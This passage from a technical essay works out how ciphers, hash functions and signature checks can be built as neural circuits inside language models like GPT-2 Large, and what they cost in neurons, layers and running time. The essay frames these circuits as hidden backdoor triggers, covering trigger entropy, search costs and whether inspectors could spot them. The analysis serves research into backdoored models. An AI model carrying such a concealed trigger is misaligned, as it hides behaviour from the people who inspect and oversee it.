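The bracket program seems to have transferred reasonably well. Random noise damaged that model more when Vergara-Browne and Soto added it to the subspace that held the program's variables than when they added it elsewhere, which suggests that the model used those variables. Adding and counting transferred poorly. The compiled counter ignores every letter except x, so changing y to z should have made no difference, but the distilled model nearly always failed after that change. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that a fully transferred algorithm should work on every input, not only on those near the training data. They suggest that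 some algorithms may be harder to learn than others and point to RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP that *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed as a guide to what transformers learn easily. They tested one language model and used one random seed per experiment.

These results give little reason to think that distillation could install a working hash function. A network that gets half of its long carries wrong would almost never produce a correct digest, so cryptography needs the exactness of hand-written weights.

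### Depth, width and repeated passes

Weiss and colleagues observe that a transformer iterates through its layers, not along its input. Because the number of layers is fixed when the model is built, a single pass can perform only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the previous result. Steps that do not depend on each other can share a layer. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that computes two fractions and subtracts one from the other. The resulting model was wider than the one for a single fraction but had the same number of layers.

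A C-RASP program needs at most as many transformer blocks as it has counts nested inside one another, however long the input is. Two blocks are enough to check brackets, because the program counts violations, which themselves depend on counts. Yang and Chiang prove this bound by first translating the program into a logical formula. They note that compiling C-RASP directly would use fewer dimensions but more layers.

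A network can add two seven-bit numbers using many layers or one very wide layer. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) adds column by column, as people do on paper, and each column needs the carry from the one before. Each column takes eight ReLU layers, for a total of 56. Yang and colleagues show that a single feed-forward layer can act as a lookup table for any function of m bits, with one neuron for each of the 2^m possible inputs. The two numbers have 14 bits in total, so the layer needs 16,384 neurons.

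For addition, there is a much better method than either. In 47 + 38, the carry into the tens column is 1 because 7 + 8 is at least 10. In binary, the carry into each column is likewise 1 when the lower digits of the two numbers add up to at least that column's place value. Two neurons can test this, so a single layer of about 20 neurons can compute all seven carries and the sum. The paper method needed 56 layers, but addition itself does not. Showing how deep a network must be requires ruling out shortcuts like this, which is usually much harder than finding them.

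Running the network repeatedly is another way to get more sequential steps when there is no shortcut. Bates's software compiles Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape and can carry out any algorithm, into transformers. Each pass through the compiled transformer performs one step of the machine. A feed-forward lookup table with one neuron for each combination of state and symbol determines what to write and which way to move. The adder then updates the tape position, and attention layers search the history for the symbol last written there.

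Bates's example also checks brackets. With a limit of 100 steps, the model has a residual stream of 59 dimensions and nine self-attention layers. Each doubling of the limit adds one layer to the search, so a limit of a million steps would need 22 layers. The Turing machine takes nine steps to accept the two-character string "()", whereas the C-RASP version needs one pass through two blocks for a string of any length. But Bates's method works for any Turing machine, as long as the run stays within the step limit.

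Each pass adds a complete internal vector to the history, whereas a chatbot normally feeds back only the token it has chosen. Writing out intermediate steps as text still extends what a fixed-depth transformer can compute. Bates cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, with a polynomial number of such steps, transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time.

Bates reports that this transformer is numerically exact because it works with zeros and ones. The package's other design, a recurrent network, stores a whole stack of symbols in the digits of a single number. In its most compact version, removing a symbol multiplies any rounding error by 40, so even with 64-bit arithmetic the network can reliably remove only about nine symbols, which is enough to check eight brackets.

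Ciphers and hash functions are difficult to fit into one forward pass because they have many rounds, each using the previous round's output. Nobody has published a shortcut through all the rounds of a well-designed cipher, and a lookup table for a 128-bit secret would need 2¹²⁸ neurons.

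## How much of a model a cipher takes up

AES can be computed without a lookup table for a whole 128-bit secret, which would be too large to build. It divides its 128-bit block into 16 bytes and scrambles them over several rounds, using small operations on one byte or a few bits at a time. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used this structure in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, presented at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt, to write AES as a network of ReLU neurons. Their suggested uses include decrypting an encrypted input, checking that an input is authorised and embedding a secret backdoor. The construction is simple enough for anyone to work out its size. Depending on what one counts, it takes up from a fraction of a per cent to most of a language model.

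AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte with another using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with a round key, which is 128 bits derived from the key. The mixing and the combining both consist of XORs, where the XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. AES also combines the block with a round key before the first round, and it skips the mixing in the last. Rearranging bytes adds nothing to the size of the network, because it only changes which weights connect to which neurons, so only the S-boxes and XORs need to be counted.

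### Corner functions

Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on the same work, builds all of these operations from one component, the corner function. This is a single ReLU neuron that is non-zero on exactly one pattern of input bits. The name comes from picturing the eight possible settings of three bits as the corners of a cube. Shamir's example is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1),

which outputs 1 for the pattern 101 and 0 for the other seven. For 101 the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. For 111 the middle bit lowers it to 0, and for 000 it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

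The same method works for any pattern. Each bit that should be 1 gets a weight of 1, each bit that should be 0 gets a weight of −1, and the offset is one minus the number of ones in the pattern. A matching input gives 1. Every wrong bit lowers the sum by 1, so all other patterns give 0.

A sum of corner functions can reproduce any table of bits, with one neuron for each input pattern whose answer is 1. XOR has the answer 1 for the patterns 10 and 01, so it takes two neurons:

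XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The S-box takes in eight bits and returns eight. Each output bit is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so it needs 128 corner functions. All eight output bits need 8 × 128 = 1,024 neurons, which can be placed in one layer. These formulas are correct only when the inputs are zeros and ones, and Gerault and colleagues recovered the keys of such networks by feeding them other numbers.

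### From one byte to the whole cipher

Ten rounds with 16 S-boxes each make 160 S-boxes, which take 160 × 1,024 = 163,840 neurons. This count excludes the XORs and applies when the builder knows the key in advance. In a later version of the talk, Shamir stores the key among the network's internal weights, so the builder can work out the round keys beforehand. XORing a bit x with a known key bit then gives either x or 1 − x, and a network can compute both without a neuron.

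A check that uses the secret as the key to encrypt a public block, like the one-way function described earlier, needs more neurons. Because the secret arrives with the input, the network has to compute the round keys itself. For AES-128 this takes another 40 S-boxes, for a total of 200 S-boxes and 204,800 neurons. AES-192 and AES-256, with 12 and 14 rounds, need even more.

The number of neurons the mixing step needs depends heavily on how it is built. For each group of four bytes it computes 32 output bits, each the XOR of five or seven input bits. If no intermediate results are reused, this takes 152 two-bit XORs per group and 5,472 for the whole cipher, or 10,944 neurons, which adds about 7 per cent to the S-box count. Shamir instead describes part of the mixing, the multiplication of a byte by the constants 2 and 3 in AES's own arithmetic, as two more byte-to-byte tables. Taken literally,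 with 1,024 neurons per table, those multiplications would need 294,912 neurons, far more than the S-boxes. The code that Gerault and colleagues released includes an optimised version with T-tables, a standard trick that merges the S-box and the multiplications into a single lookup.

The S-boxes also use more neurons than they need. AES replaces the byte 00000000 with 01100011, which has four ones, so Shamir's layout contains four copies of the neuron that detects 00000000, one for each of those output bits. One neuron with four outgoing weights would be enough. Only the byte 01010010 maps to eight zeros and needs no neuron, so 255 neurons are enough for an S-box. All the S-boxes in the cipher would then use 40,800 neurons, about a quarter of the original figure.

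### The share of GPT-2 Large

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 5,120 feed-forward neurons each, or 184,320 in all. The S-boxes of AES-128 take up 163,840 neurons, which is 89 per cent of that total. If the secret is the key, the circuit needs 204,800 neurons, or 111 per cent of it. The model's layer sizes, together with vectors of 1,280 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, imply 774,030,080 parameters, which matches the 774 million listed for the model in the documentation of the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026).

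The same circuit is small when measured by parameters. Each corner neuron has eight input weights, at most one offset and one output weight, so the S-boxes contain about 1.64 million non-zero numbers, or 0.21 per cent of GPT-2 Large's parameters.

Computers usually store a layer's weights as a full matrix, including the zeros. In a separate AES network, each S-box layer would have 16,384 neurons, and each neuron would have a weight for each of the 128 input bits and 128 output bits. Ten such layers would hold 42 million weights, equal to 5.4 per cent of GPT-2 Large's parameter count, and about 96 per cent of those weights would be zero. Inside GPT-2 Large, each neuron reads from and writes to a vector of 1,280 numbers, so it has 2,561 parameters whether or not the circuit uses them. The cipher's neurons would take up 420 million parameters, or 54 per cent of the model.

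| What one counts, as a share of GPT-2 Large | 1,024 neurons per S-box | 255 neurons per S-box |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 89% | 22% |
| Parameters attached to those neurons in the model | 54% | 13.5% |
| Full matrices of a separate AES network | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Non-zero weights | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The largest and smallest figures in the table differ by a factor of about 1,300, although every entry describes the same cipher and leaves out the same mixing step. The neuron count best shows how much capacity a model would lose, since a neuron that computes part of an S-box is no longer available for language. The number of non-zero weights better reflects the amount of information in the circuit. A cipher could take up less than one per cent of a model by one measure and still displace a fifth of its neurons.

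GPT-2 Large is also small by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 neurons, in 32 layers of 14,336. The S-boxes would take up 36 per cent of these neurons in Shamir's layout and 9 per cent with the duplicates removed, and the non-zero weights would make up about 0.02 per cent of the parameters. The comparison is rough for both models because neither uses plain ReLU neurons. GPT-2 uses a smooth curve instead of the ReLU, and Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two weighted sums together.

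The cipher also has to fit into the layers in the right order. One round's 16 S-boxes need 16,384 neurons in Shamir's layout, more than three of GPT-2 Large's layers contain. With 255 neurons per S-box, they need 4,080 and fit into one layer. The XORs then need layers of their own. An XOR of seven bits, built from two-bit XORs, takes three steps that depend on each other, so a full round takes four layers. The last round has no mixing and takes only one, so the ten rounds take 37 layers, one more than GPT-2 Large has. A network can combine more than two bits in one step, so 37 isn't a minimum, but depth limits a model of this size as tightly as width does.

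### Gate counts, and what depth saves

Cryptographers have counted the logic gates in these algorithms for decades, mainly for computing on encrypted data. *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE* lists an AES circuit with 6,800 AND gates, 25,124 XOR gates and 1,692 inverters, which flip a bit. A version that takes precomputed round keys has 5,440 AND gates, 20,325 XOR gates and 1,927 inverters. Both use 34 AND gates per S-box, with 200 S-boxes in the first circuit and 160 in the second. More recent designs use slightly fewer. *Fast Evaluation of S-boxes with Garbled Circuits* (2024), for example, uses 32.

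An AND gate takes one neuron, an XOR takes two, and an inverter takes none because 1 − x is linear. The circuit with ready-made round keys would need 5,440 + 2 × 20,325 = 46,090 neurons, including the mixing. Some XORs can be done with one neuron, because a transformer's residual stream carries the original bits past the neurons and the network can compute XOR as x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If every XOR worked this way, the total would fall to 25,765.

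These circuits were designed for methods in which XOR gates add almost no overhead and AND gates add a lot, so they use many extra XORs to remove a few ANDs. In a ReLU network, however, an XOR takes at least as many neurons as an AND. A circuit designed to minimise neurons would probably be different, so the figures above are better read as upper estimates.

A gate circuit saves neurons by using more layers. For example, half of the 256 possible bytes contain an odd number of ones, so a single layer of corner functions needs 128 neurons to detect them. A deeper network can XOR the bits in pairs and then XOR the results, which takes seven XORs over three layers, or 14 neurons. It needs fewer because many input patterns share each XOR result, while a corner neuron is useful for only one pattern. Each additional bit doubles the size of the single layer but adds only two neurons to the deeper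 network.

The S-box was deliberately designed with much less of this regularity than a parity check, because regularities help attackers. Cryptographers have still found circuits for it with as few as 113 gates, and others with 128 gates in which no path passes through more than 16. At one or two neurons per gate, the smallest circuit would need between 113 and 226 neurons, which is far fewer than 1,024 but only somewhat fewer than 255.

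This saving requires more layers. With the 16-step circuit and one gate per layer, an S-box takes 16 layers instead of one, and the whole cipher takes 187 instead of 37. No transformer of GPT-2's size has enough layers to run that in one pass. For a single pass, the table with 255 neurons therefore seems close to the best available compromise, and the circuits with few gates mostly don't fit.

SHA-256 needs roughly 22,700 AND gates for each 512-bit block of input, over three times as many as AES with its key derivation. The standard prescribes 600 additions of 32-bit numbers per block, and an ordinary adder needs 31 AND gates for each. The remaining gates come from two other operations, each of which takes one AND gate per bit in every one of the block's 64 rounds.

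A network can add without working column by column, as the seven-bit adder with about 20 neurons does. But that method compares sums with place values, and for 32-bit numbers the sums approach 2³³. The 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number only up to 2²⁴, so the network would have to split each number into pieces and pass carries between them, which takes more layers. Even at one layer per round, 64 rounds would need more layers than GPT-2 Large has. AES would be the better choice if only size mattered.

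### Running time

The code released with *Deep Neural Cryptography* includes timings for AES implemented as a neural network that runs beside a language model. In the more favourable comparison, AES processed 10,000 blocks in 11.1 milliseconds and GPT-2 Large took 539 milliseconds, so AES added about 2 per cent to the running time. The documentation doesn't state how much text the GPT-2 timing covers or what hardware was used, which makes the ratio hard to interpret.

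The other comparison fixes the text at 2,048 tokens, or about 512 AES blocks at four bytes per token. AES took 6.18 milliseconds and GPT-2 Large took 30.1, so encrypting or decrypting everything the model reads would add about a fifth to its running time. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds on the same text, 290 times as long as AES.

The timings also depend on things other than the cipher. The number of blocks fell by a factof about 20 between the two comparisons, but AES's running time fell by less than half. Much of that time must therefore go to starting the calculation, regardless of the number of blocks. A separate speed test of the same code encrypted 10,000 blocks in 3.5 milliseconds, less than a third of the 11.1 milliseconds in the comparison with GPT-2 Large. Reviewers for the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs Eurocrypt, reproduced the results, which makes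 coding errors less likely but doesn't settle which ratio a user should expect.

A trigger check needs less computation than either benchmark. It might encrypt one block per message instead of the whole text, and the code processed a single block in about 0.35 milliseconds. If the hardware was the same, that is around 1 per cent of the time GPT-2 Large took to process 2,048 tokens.

The benchmarked network includes protection against inputs that are not bits, though Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found that it needs a further safeguard on real hardware. The protection adds little to the network's size. By the formulas in Shamir's talk, it takes six neurons for each input bit and two for each output bit. That makes 1,024 neurons for AES, as many as one S-box. In the speed test, it made a batch of 10,000 blocks 0.3 per cent slower.

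These results show that speed isn't an obstacle to running AES in a neural network, but the benchmark adds a second network next to the language model, so it doesn't measure the effect of putting a cipher inside the model. A circuit that occupies neurons the model already has would add no running time, since the computer multiplies matrices of the same size whatever the weights are for. However, the model would lose whatever those neurons did before.

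### Sharing neurons with the rest of the model

All the counts so far are for a cipher with its own neurons. Trained models appear to use fewer neurons because superposition lets them compute features (recognisable properties of the input) on shared neurons, as well as store them in shared directions. If a cipher could share neurons with the model's other work, or if its parts could share neurons with each other, it might take up considerably less of the model.

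*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how neurons can be shared when computing the AND of every pair among m features. The obvious network uses one neuron for each pair, about m²/2 in total. In the paper's construction, each neuron adds up a small random selection of the features, with an offset of −1, so it is positive when at least two of them are on. To find out whether features a and b are both on, a later layer averages the neurons whose selections include both. Other features will make some of these neurons positive, but this is rare if few features are on at any time, so the average is close to the right answer.

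The idea extends to whole circuits. A network d neurons wide can emulate a sparse circuit about d^1.5 wide, up to logarithmic factors, with additional layers to keep errors from accumulating with depth. For GPT-2 Large, which has 5,120 neurons per layer, the formula gives a circuit about 366,000 wide if constants and logarithms are ignored. That is over 20 times the 16,384 neurons of an AES round in Shamir's layout.

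Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that such savings have a limit. A network that computes m′ features in superposition needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A layer can store far more features than it can compute, and the number it can store may grow exponentially with its width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), treats this gap between storing and computing as one of the main results of the theory. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes within a factor of √(log m′) of their lower bound on neurons, so the bound is nearly tight for the problems they study.

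However, the lower bounds don't directly limit AES, because they apply to a network design that must handle every task in a large family, such as every possible choice of m′ pairs, with only the weights changing. A single fixed function can be much simpler than its family. For example, the S-box needs only 32 AND gates, which doesn't follow from any general bound of this kind.

The sparsity condition is the obstacle for AES. Hänni and colleagues call a circuit s-sparse if at most s of its bits are on at the input and after every layer, and their model requires s to be small. A good cipher's intermediate state looks random, so about 64 of AES's 128 state bits are on after each round, and the number rarely falls below 47.

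In the pairwise-AND construction, the error in reading off a result grows with s² and shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so keeping the error constant requires the number of neurons to grow with s⁴. For s = 64 that is about 17 million neurons, before logarithmic factors, while GPT-2 Large has 184,320 across all its layers. Adler and Shavit allow for more active features but add a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, where v is the number of active inputs out of m. With v = 64 and m = 128, that factor is around 10²². Using a separate neuron for every possible pair of the 128 bits would take only 8,128 neurons.

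The third calculation concerns storage. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map able to read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number active at once. That suggests a width of about 4,000 for 64 active bits, whereas giving each of the 128 bits its own dimension takes 128, so storing the bits in overlapping directions would make the state larger.

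A cleverer construction might do better than these, but Adler and Shavit point to evidence that the difficulty is general. A single layer that could compute pairwise ANDs with substantially fewer neurons than outputs, with no limit on how many inputs are on, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This is the widely held belief that no algorithm can search a long list of bit strings for two that never have a 1 in the same position much faster than by checking nearly all pairs. The argument is about how the required computation grows for very large problems, so it makes a big saving on dense inputs implausible in general but doesn't rule out a small one at the scale of AES.

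Sharing directions with the model's other features is also difficult because a cipher tolerates no errors. Suppose the 128 bits of the state lay along random directions in GPT-2 Large's 1,280-dimensional residual stream. These directions would be nearly perpendicular, but each bit would still pick up a little of the other 127. Even after an offset cancels the average effect, at least one bit would be wrong in about 9 per cent of states, by a rough estimate, and after ten rounds more than half of the results would be wrong. If only three features were on at a time, the same arrangement would almost never fail. Exactly perpendicular directions would avoid the problem, but they would take up a tenth of the stream, and the model's own features would have to be kept out of them.

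Encoding each byte as one of 256 signals, instead of as a pattern of eight bits, avoids the density problem. The state then has 4,096 signals, of which exactly 16 are on. This doesn't help much, because with s = 16 the pairwise-AND construction still needs about 65,000 neurons before logarithmic factors, compared with 4,080 for one round of ordinary S-boxes. Handling each byte separately, as two half-bytes with 16 signals each, leaves only two signals on, which is as sparse as the theory could require. But each byte then has only 256 ANDs that can share neurons. The formulas leave their constants unstated, so they don't show whether sharing would save any neurons at that size, and nobody seems to have tried it.

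## How the cost grows with key length

The S-box counts for AES-128 apply to a check with one key length. Someone who wanted a safer trigger would lengthen the key, but "key length" can mean three different quantities.

*Trigger entropy* is the number of bits a searcher must effectively guess. It depends on how the builder chose the secret and does not show in the circuit. The *key size* or *digest size* of a symmetric algorithm such as AES or SHA-256 is set by the algorithm's design, which allows only a few sizes. The *size of a public key* is the length of the numbers that anyone can use to verify a signature. Those numbers are already known, so attackers try to solve the mathematical problem behind the key, which must be long enough to make that as hard as guessing a secret. A string of 28 random lower-case letters, an AES-128 key and a 3,072-bit RSA key all give roughly 128 bits of protection,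 but checks based on them differ greatly in size.

### Hashed secrets

SHA-256 reads its input in blocks of 512 bits. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies how to fill the last block. The computation appends a 1 to a message of ℓ bits, then enough zeros to leave exactly 64 bits free, and writes ℓ into those. Padding therefore takes at least 65 bits, and the number of blocks is (ℓ + 65)/512, rounded up. One block can hold a message of up to 447 bits, or 55 eight-bit characters, and two blocks can hold up to 119 characters. The current edition, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), made no technical changes.

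Each block goes through one *compression*, a sequence of 64 steps that mixes the block into a 256-bit running value. The work doesn't depend on the block's contents, so a one-letter password and a 55-letter one need the same circuit, with about 22,700 AND gates. A 56th character adds a second block, which doubles the number of gates. It also doubles the depth, because each compression starts from the previous one's output.

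A builder who picks random characters has no reason to go beyond the first block, because 55 random lower-case letters have about 258 bits of entropy and the digest has only 256. If the secret has more entropy than the digest has bits, trying arbitrary inputs until one matches is quicker than looking for the secret. A search therefore takes about 2^min(e, d) attempts, where e is the secret's entropy and d the digest length, both in bits. Natural sentences need more letters for the same entropy. By common estimates, English prose carries between one and one and a half bits per letter, so a sentence with 128 bits of entropy would be around a hundred letters long and need two blocks.

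A shorter digest barely shrinks the circuit, because SHA-224 is SHA-256 with different starting values and the last 32 bits of the result cut off. SHA-512, which has a longer digest, needs a larger circuit because it works on 1,024-bit blocks in 80 steps and uses 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The method that gives 22,700 AND gates for SHA-256 gives about 58,100 for one block of SHA-512, or 2.6 times as many.

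For a sound hash function with a d-bit digest, finding two inputs with the same digest takes about 2^(d/2) attempts, so designers of signature schemes double the digest length. A hashed trigger has little need for this extra length, because setting it off requires matching one particular digest, which takes about 2^d attempts. For the same reason, the ease of finding two inputs with the same MD5 digest did not help in solving Jane Street's puzzle.

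### AES keys

For AES, a longer key requires a larger circuit. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* specifies 10 rounds for 128-bit keys, 12 for 192-bit keys and 14 for 256-bit keys. Each round uses 16 S-boxes, so if the builder computes the round keys beforehand, the circuit has 160, 192 or 224 S-boxes respectively. AES-192 therefore needs 1.2 times as many S-boxes as AES-128, and AES-256 needs 1.4 times as many.

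If the secret is the key, the circuit must also derive the round keys, and the size of that part doesn't increase steadily with key length. AES-192 needs fewer S-boxes to derive its round keys than AES-128 because it passes only every sixth 32-bit word through the S-box instead of every fourth.

| | AES-128 | AES-192 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-boxes in the rounds | 160 | 192 | 224 |
| S-boxes for deriving round keys | 40 | 32 | 52 |
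| All S-boxes | 200 | 224 | 276 |
| Neurons, at 255 per S-box | 51,000 | 57,120 | 70,380 |
| Layers for the rounds, at four per full round | 37 | 45 | 53 |

The neuron counts exclude the mixing, whose size grows with the number of rounds in much the same way. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key adds 19,380 neurons, or about 150 for each extra bit. The extra layers matter more for a model like GPT-2 Large, whose 36 layers are already one too few for AES-128 built this way. The protection against inputs that are not bits also grows slowly. Shamir et al. describe its overhead as constant in layers and linear in neurons. It would take 1,792 neurons for a 256-bit key and a 128-bit result, compared with 1,024 for a 128-bit key.

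A check that encrypts one public block under the secret key gives no more protection with AES-256 than with AES-128. The block is 128 bits long for every key size, so the check compares only 128 bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and 2¹²⁸ possible results, so on average 2¹²⁸ keys pass. A searcher who tries random keys will find one after about 2¹²⁸ attempts. To get 256-bit protection, the check has to encrypt two public blocks under the same key and compare both results. That takes 2 × 224 + 52 = 500 S-boxes, 2.5 times as many as AES-128.

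A longer key doesn't help if a searcher can feed the network numbers other than 0 and 1 and the builder hasn't protected against such inputs. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports an attack that recovers the key from such networks with a number of queries proportional to 128 times the number of rounds, whatever the key size.

### Public keys

Signature checks grow faster, partly because their keys have to grow faster than the protection they give. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online collection of official guidance, reproduces NIST's table of key sizes with comparable strength and lists the European recommendations used for the last row below.

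| Strength in bits | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

An elliptic-curve key must be twice as long as its security level in bits, because the best general attack on a curve with f-bit numbers takes about 2^(f/2) steps. RSA keys must be much longer because factoring methods are much faster than trying possible divisors, and their advantage increases with the size of the number being factored.

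The number of gates needed to verify an RSA signature grows faster than the key length. To verify a signature, a program raises it to a fixed public power and keeps the remainder after dividing by the key. With the usual power of 65,537, which is 2¹⁶ + 1, this takes 16 squarings and one further multiplication. Multiplying two k-bit numbers by the school method pairs every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes k² AND gates before any adding up. For a 3,072-bit key, that is 9.4 million gates per multiplication and about 160 million for the whole check, even without the divisions, compared with 184,320 neurons in GPT-2 Large.

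The work grows with the square of the key length, so a key five times as long takes 25 times the work. Karatsuba's method, a faster way of multiplying that trades some multiplications for additions, would reduce that factor to about 13. Methods with nearly linear growth are useful only for numbers much longer than any key.

Elliptic-curve checks use shorter numbers but multiply them more often. Doubling the key length quadruples the work per multiplication and doubles the number of multiplications, so the total work grows eightfold. A check with 256-bit numbers takes a few thousand multiplications, each with 65,536 bit products, so it also needs hundreds of millions of gates.

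| Check | Growth in size from 128-bit to 256-bit strength |
|---|---|
| Secret hashed with SHA-256 | None |
| Secret used as an AES key | 2.5 times |
| Elliptic-curve signature | About 8 times |
| RSA signature | About 25 times (13 with Karatsuba's method) |

What a builder gets in return for a signature's size is non-replicability, which a hashed password lacks at any length.

### A signature check with four layers

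Size and depth need not grow together. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose theorem shows that a signature trigger is infeasible to find, also describe a signature check only four layers deep. It uses a scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices. The message m is a string of k bits and the signature σ a string of ℓ bits. The public key consists of n tables of numbers A₁, …, Aₙ and n target values y₁, …, yₙ. The signature is valid if

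m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q)

for every i, where q is a power of two. The left-hand side is the sum of those entries of Aᵢ whose row corresponds to a 1 in the message and whose column corresponds to a 1 in the signature. Anyone can add these up. Finding a string of zeros and ones that satisfies all n equations is infeasible without the secret key.

The network's first layer computes the AND of every message bit with every signature bit. For each equation, the second layer forms the weighted sum of those products, subtracts the target to get a difference z, and outputs sin(πz/q). The sine is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q, so this step replaces modular division. With q = 16, z = 32 gives sin(2π) = 0 and the equation holds, while z = 8 gives sin(π/2) = 1 and it fails. The third layer turns values near zero into 1 and all others into 0, and the fourth checks that all n results are 1. Accepting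 values near zero is safe because the scheme's security proof also rules out forgeries that satisfy the equations only approximately.

The check runs in parallel with the original network, so adding it to a network of depth d gives one of depth max(d, 4). A network with four or more layers gets no deeper, however long the key is. The check's depth stays fixed because its equations are linear in the products from the first layer. RSA in its usual form can't be computed this way, since each squaring needs the result of the one before.

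The width still grows, because the first layer has k × ℓ units, and doubling both lengths quadruples it. Goldwasser and colleagues give no concrete sizes and describe the overhead as small within a large network. If the message had 256 bits and the signature 10,000, the first layer would have 2.56 million units, 14 times as many neurons as GPT-2 Large has in total. The construction also uses sine units and hard thresholds instead of ReLU neurons, so it would not transfer directly to a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues chose the scheme because its circuits resemble naturally trained networks, but they could not prove from that resemblance that an inspector would fail to notice the check.

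### The arithmetic of guessing

A searcher's work grows by a different law, doubling with every bit of trigger entropy. At 10¹² guesses a second, trying every possibility takes:

| Trigger | Entropy in bits | Time to try every possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two words from a list of 10,000 | 27 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Random 40-bit string | 40 | 1.1 seconds |
| Random 64-bit string | 64 | 213 days |
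| Random 80-bit string | 80 | 38,000 years |
| Twenty random lower-case letters | 94 | 630 million years |
| Random 128-bit string | 128 | 11 billion billion years |

On average, the search succeeds after trying half of the possible keys. The entries for words and letters assume that the builder chose them at random. A meaningful twenty-letter phrase has far less than 94 bits of entropy.

The rate of 10¹² guesses a second would be unrealistic for someone who had to query the model for each guess. GPT-2 Large, at its benchmark speed of about 33 messages of 2,048 tokens a second, would take about a thousand years to try all 40-bit strings. Shorter messages and more copies of the model would speed this up, but every guess would still require running the full model.

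Someone who has the weights and has found the check can copy it out and test guesses without running the model. For a hashed trigger, the searcher needs only the target digest and the name of the hash function, and can then use ordinary software or specialised chips. A 40-bit secret that would take centuries to find through a query interface takes about a second to find once someone has extracted the check. A trigger in a published model therefore needs enough entropy to withstand a search on the fastest hardware available.

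Faster hardware makes little difference when the secret is long, because a thousandfold increase in speed offsets only about ten bits. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, a 64-bit secret would last 18 seconds, but a 128-bit secret would still take about 11 trillion years. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would help an attacker more because it needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. A builder would have to double the secret's entropy to keep the same margin.

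Doubling the entropy of a hashed secret doesn't enlarge the circuit as long as the secret still fits into one SHA-256 block. Going from 40 to 128 bits, or from 9 random letters to 28, makes the search about 3 × 10²⁶ times longer with a circuit of the same size. Login systems also slow down guessing by hashing the password thousands of times in a row. This would be inefficient in a network, because repeating the hash a thousand times makes the circuit a thousand times longer and slows each guess only as much as adding ten bits would slow the search. Adding three random letters would slow the search more without enlarging the circuit.

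Official recommendations for key length include a safety margin. NIST accepts 112-bit strength only until 2030 and requires at least 128 bits after that. Under the European recommendations, 80 bits is a legacy level that new systems should not use, and data that must stay safe for thirty to fifty years should have 256-bit protection. A trigger in a published model resembles such long-lived data, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep searching for the trigger after the model is no longer used.

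### How small a check could be

Other functions might give the same protection as AES and SHA-256 with fewer gates. Complexity theorists have studied this question mainly for *pseudorandom functions*, which are families of functions, one for each key. No efficient procedure can distinguish a randomly chosen member of the family from a completely random function by querying it. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A good block cipher should behave like a pseudorandom function as long as the number of queries stays well below the number that would reveal that it never gives two inputs the same output.

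A pseudorandom function must use every one of its n input bits. If it ignored one, a tester could flip that bit, see that the output never changed, and conclude that the function was not random. A circuit of two-input gates needs at least n − 1 gates to depend on n inputs. In *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and the Black-Box Natural Proof Barrier*, Fan, Li and Yang (2021) raise this lower bound to 2n minus a constant, with no unproven assumption, by showing that every smaller circuit has a pattern in its wiring that a tester can detect with a modest number of queries.

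They also prove that 2n gates, plus a term that becomes negligible relative to n, are enough if pseudorandom functions exist. Ishai, Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Sahai had shown in 2008 that some constant multiple of n suffices. The construction first shrinks the input with a hash function that uses very few gates. This function needs no cryptographic strength and only has to make it unlikely that two given inputs collide. The construction then applies an ordinary pseudorandom function to the short result. If that function needs m³ gates for m bits, and the first stage shrinks n bits to n^(1/4), the second stage needs only n^(3/4) gates, a share of the total that approaches zero as n grows.

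The upper bound is asymptotic. For an input of 10¹² bits, the shrunken version has 1,000 bits, and the second stage takes 10⁹ gates against 2 × 10¹² for the first. For an input of 128 bits, the shrunken version has between three and four bits, too few to be useful. The security guarantee is asymptotic too. For the 2n construction it grows faster than any polynomial in n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Fan and colleagues leave open whether 2n gates can give security close to exponential. Their partial result is a circuit of about 3n gates, but it is *non-uniform*, meaning that there may be no single procedure that produces it for every n.

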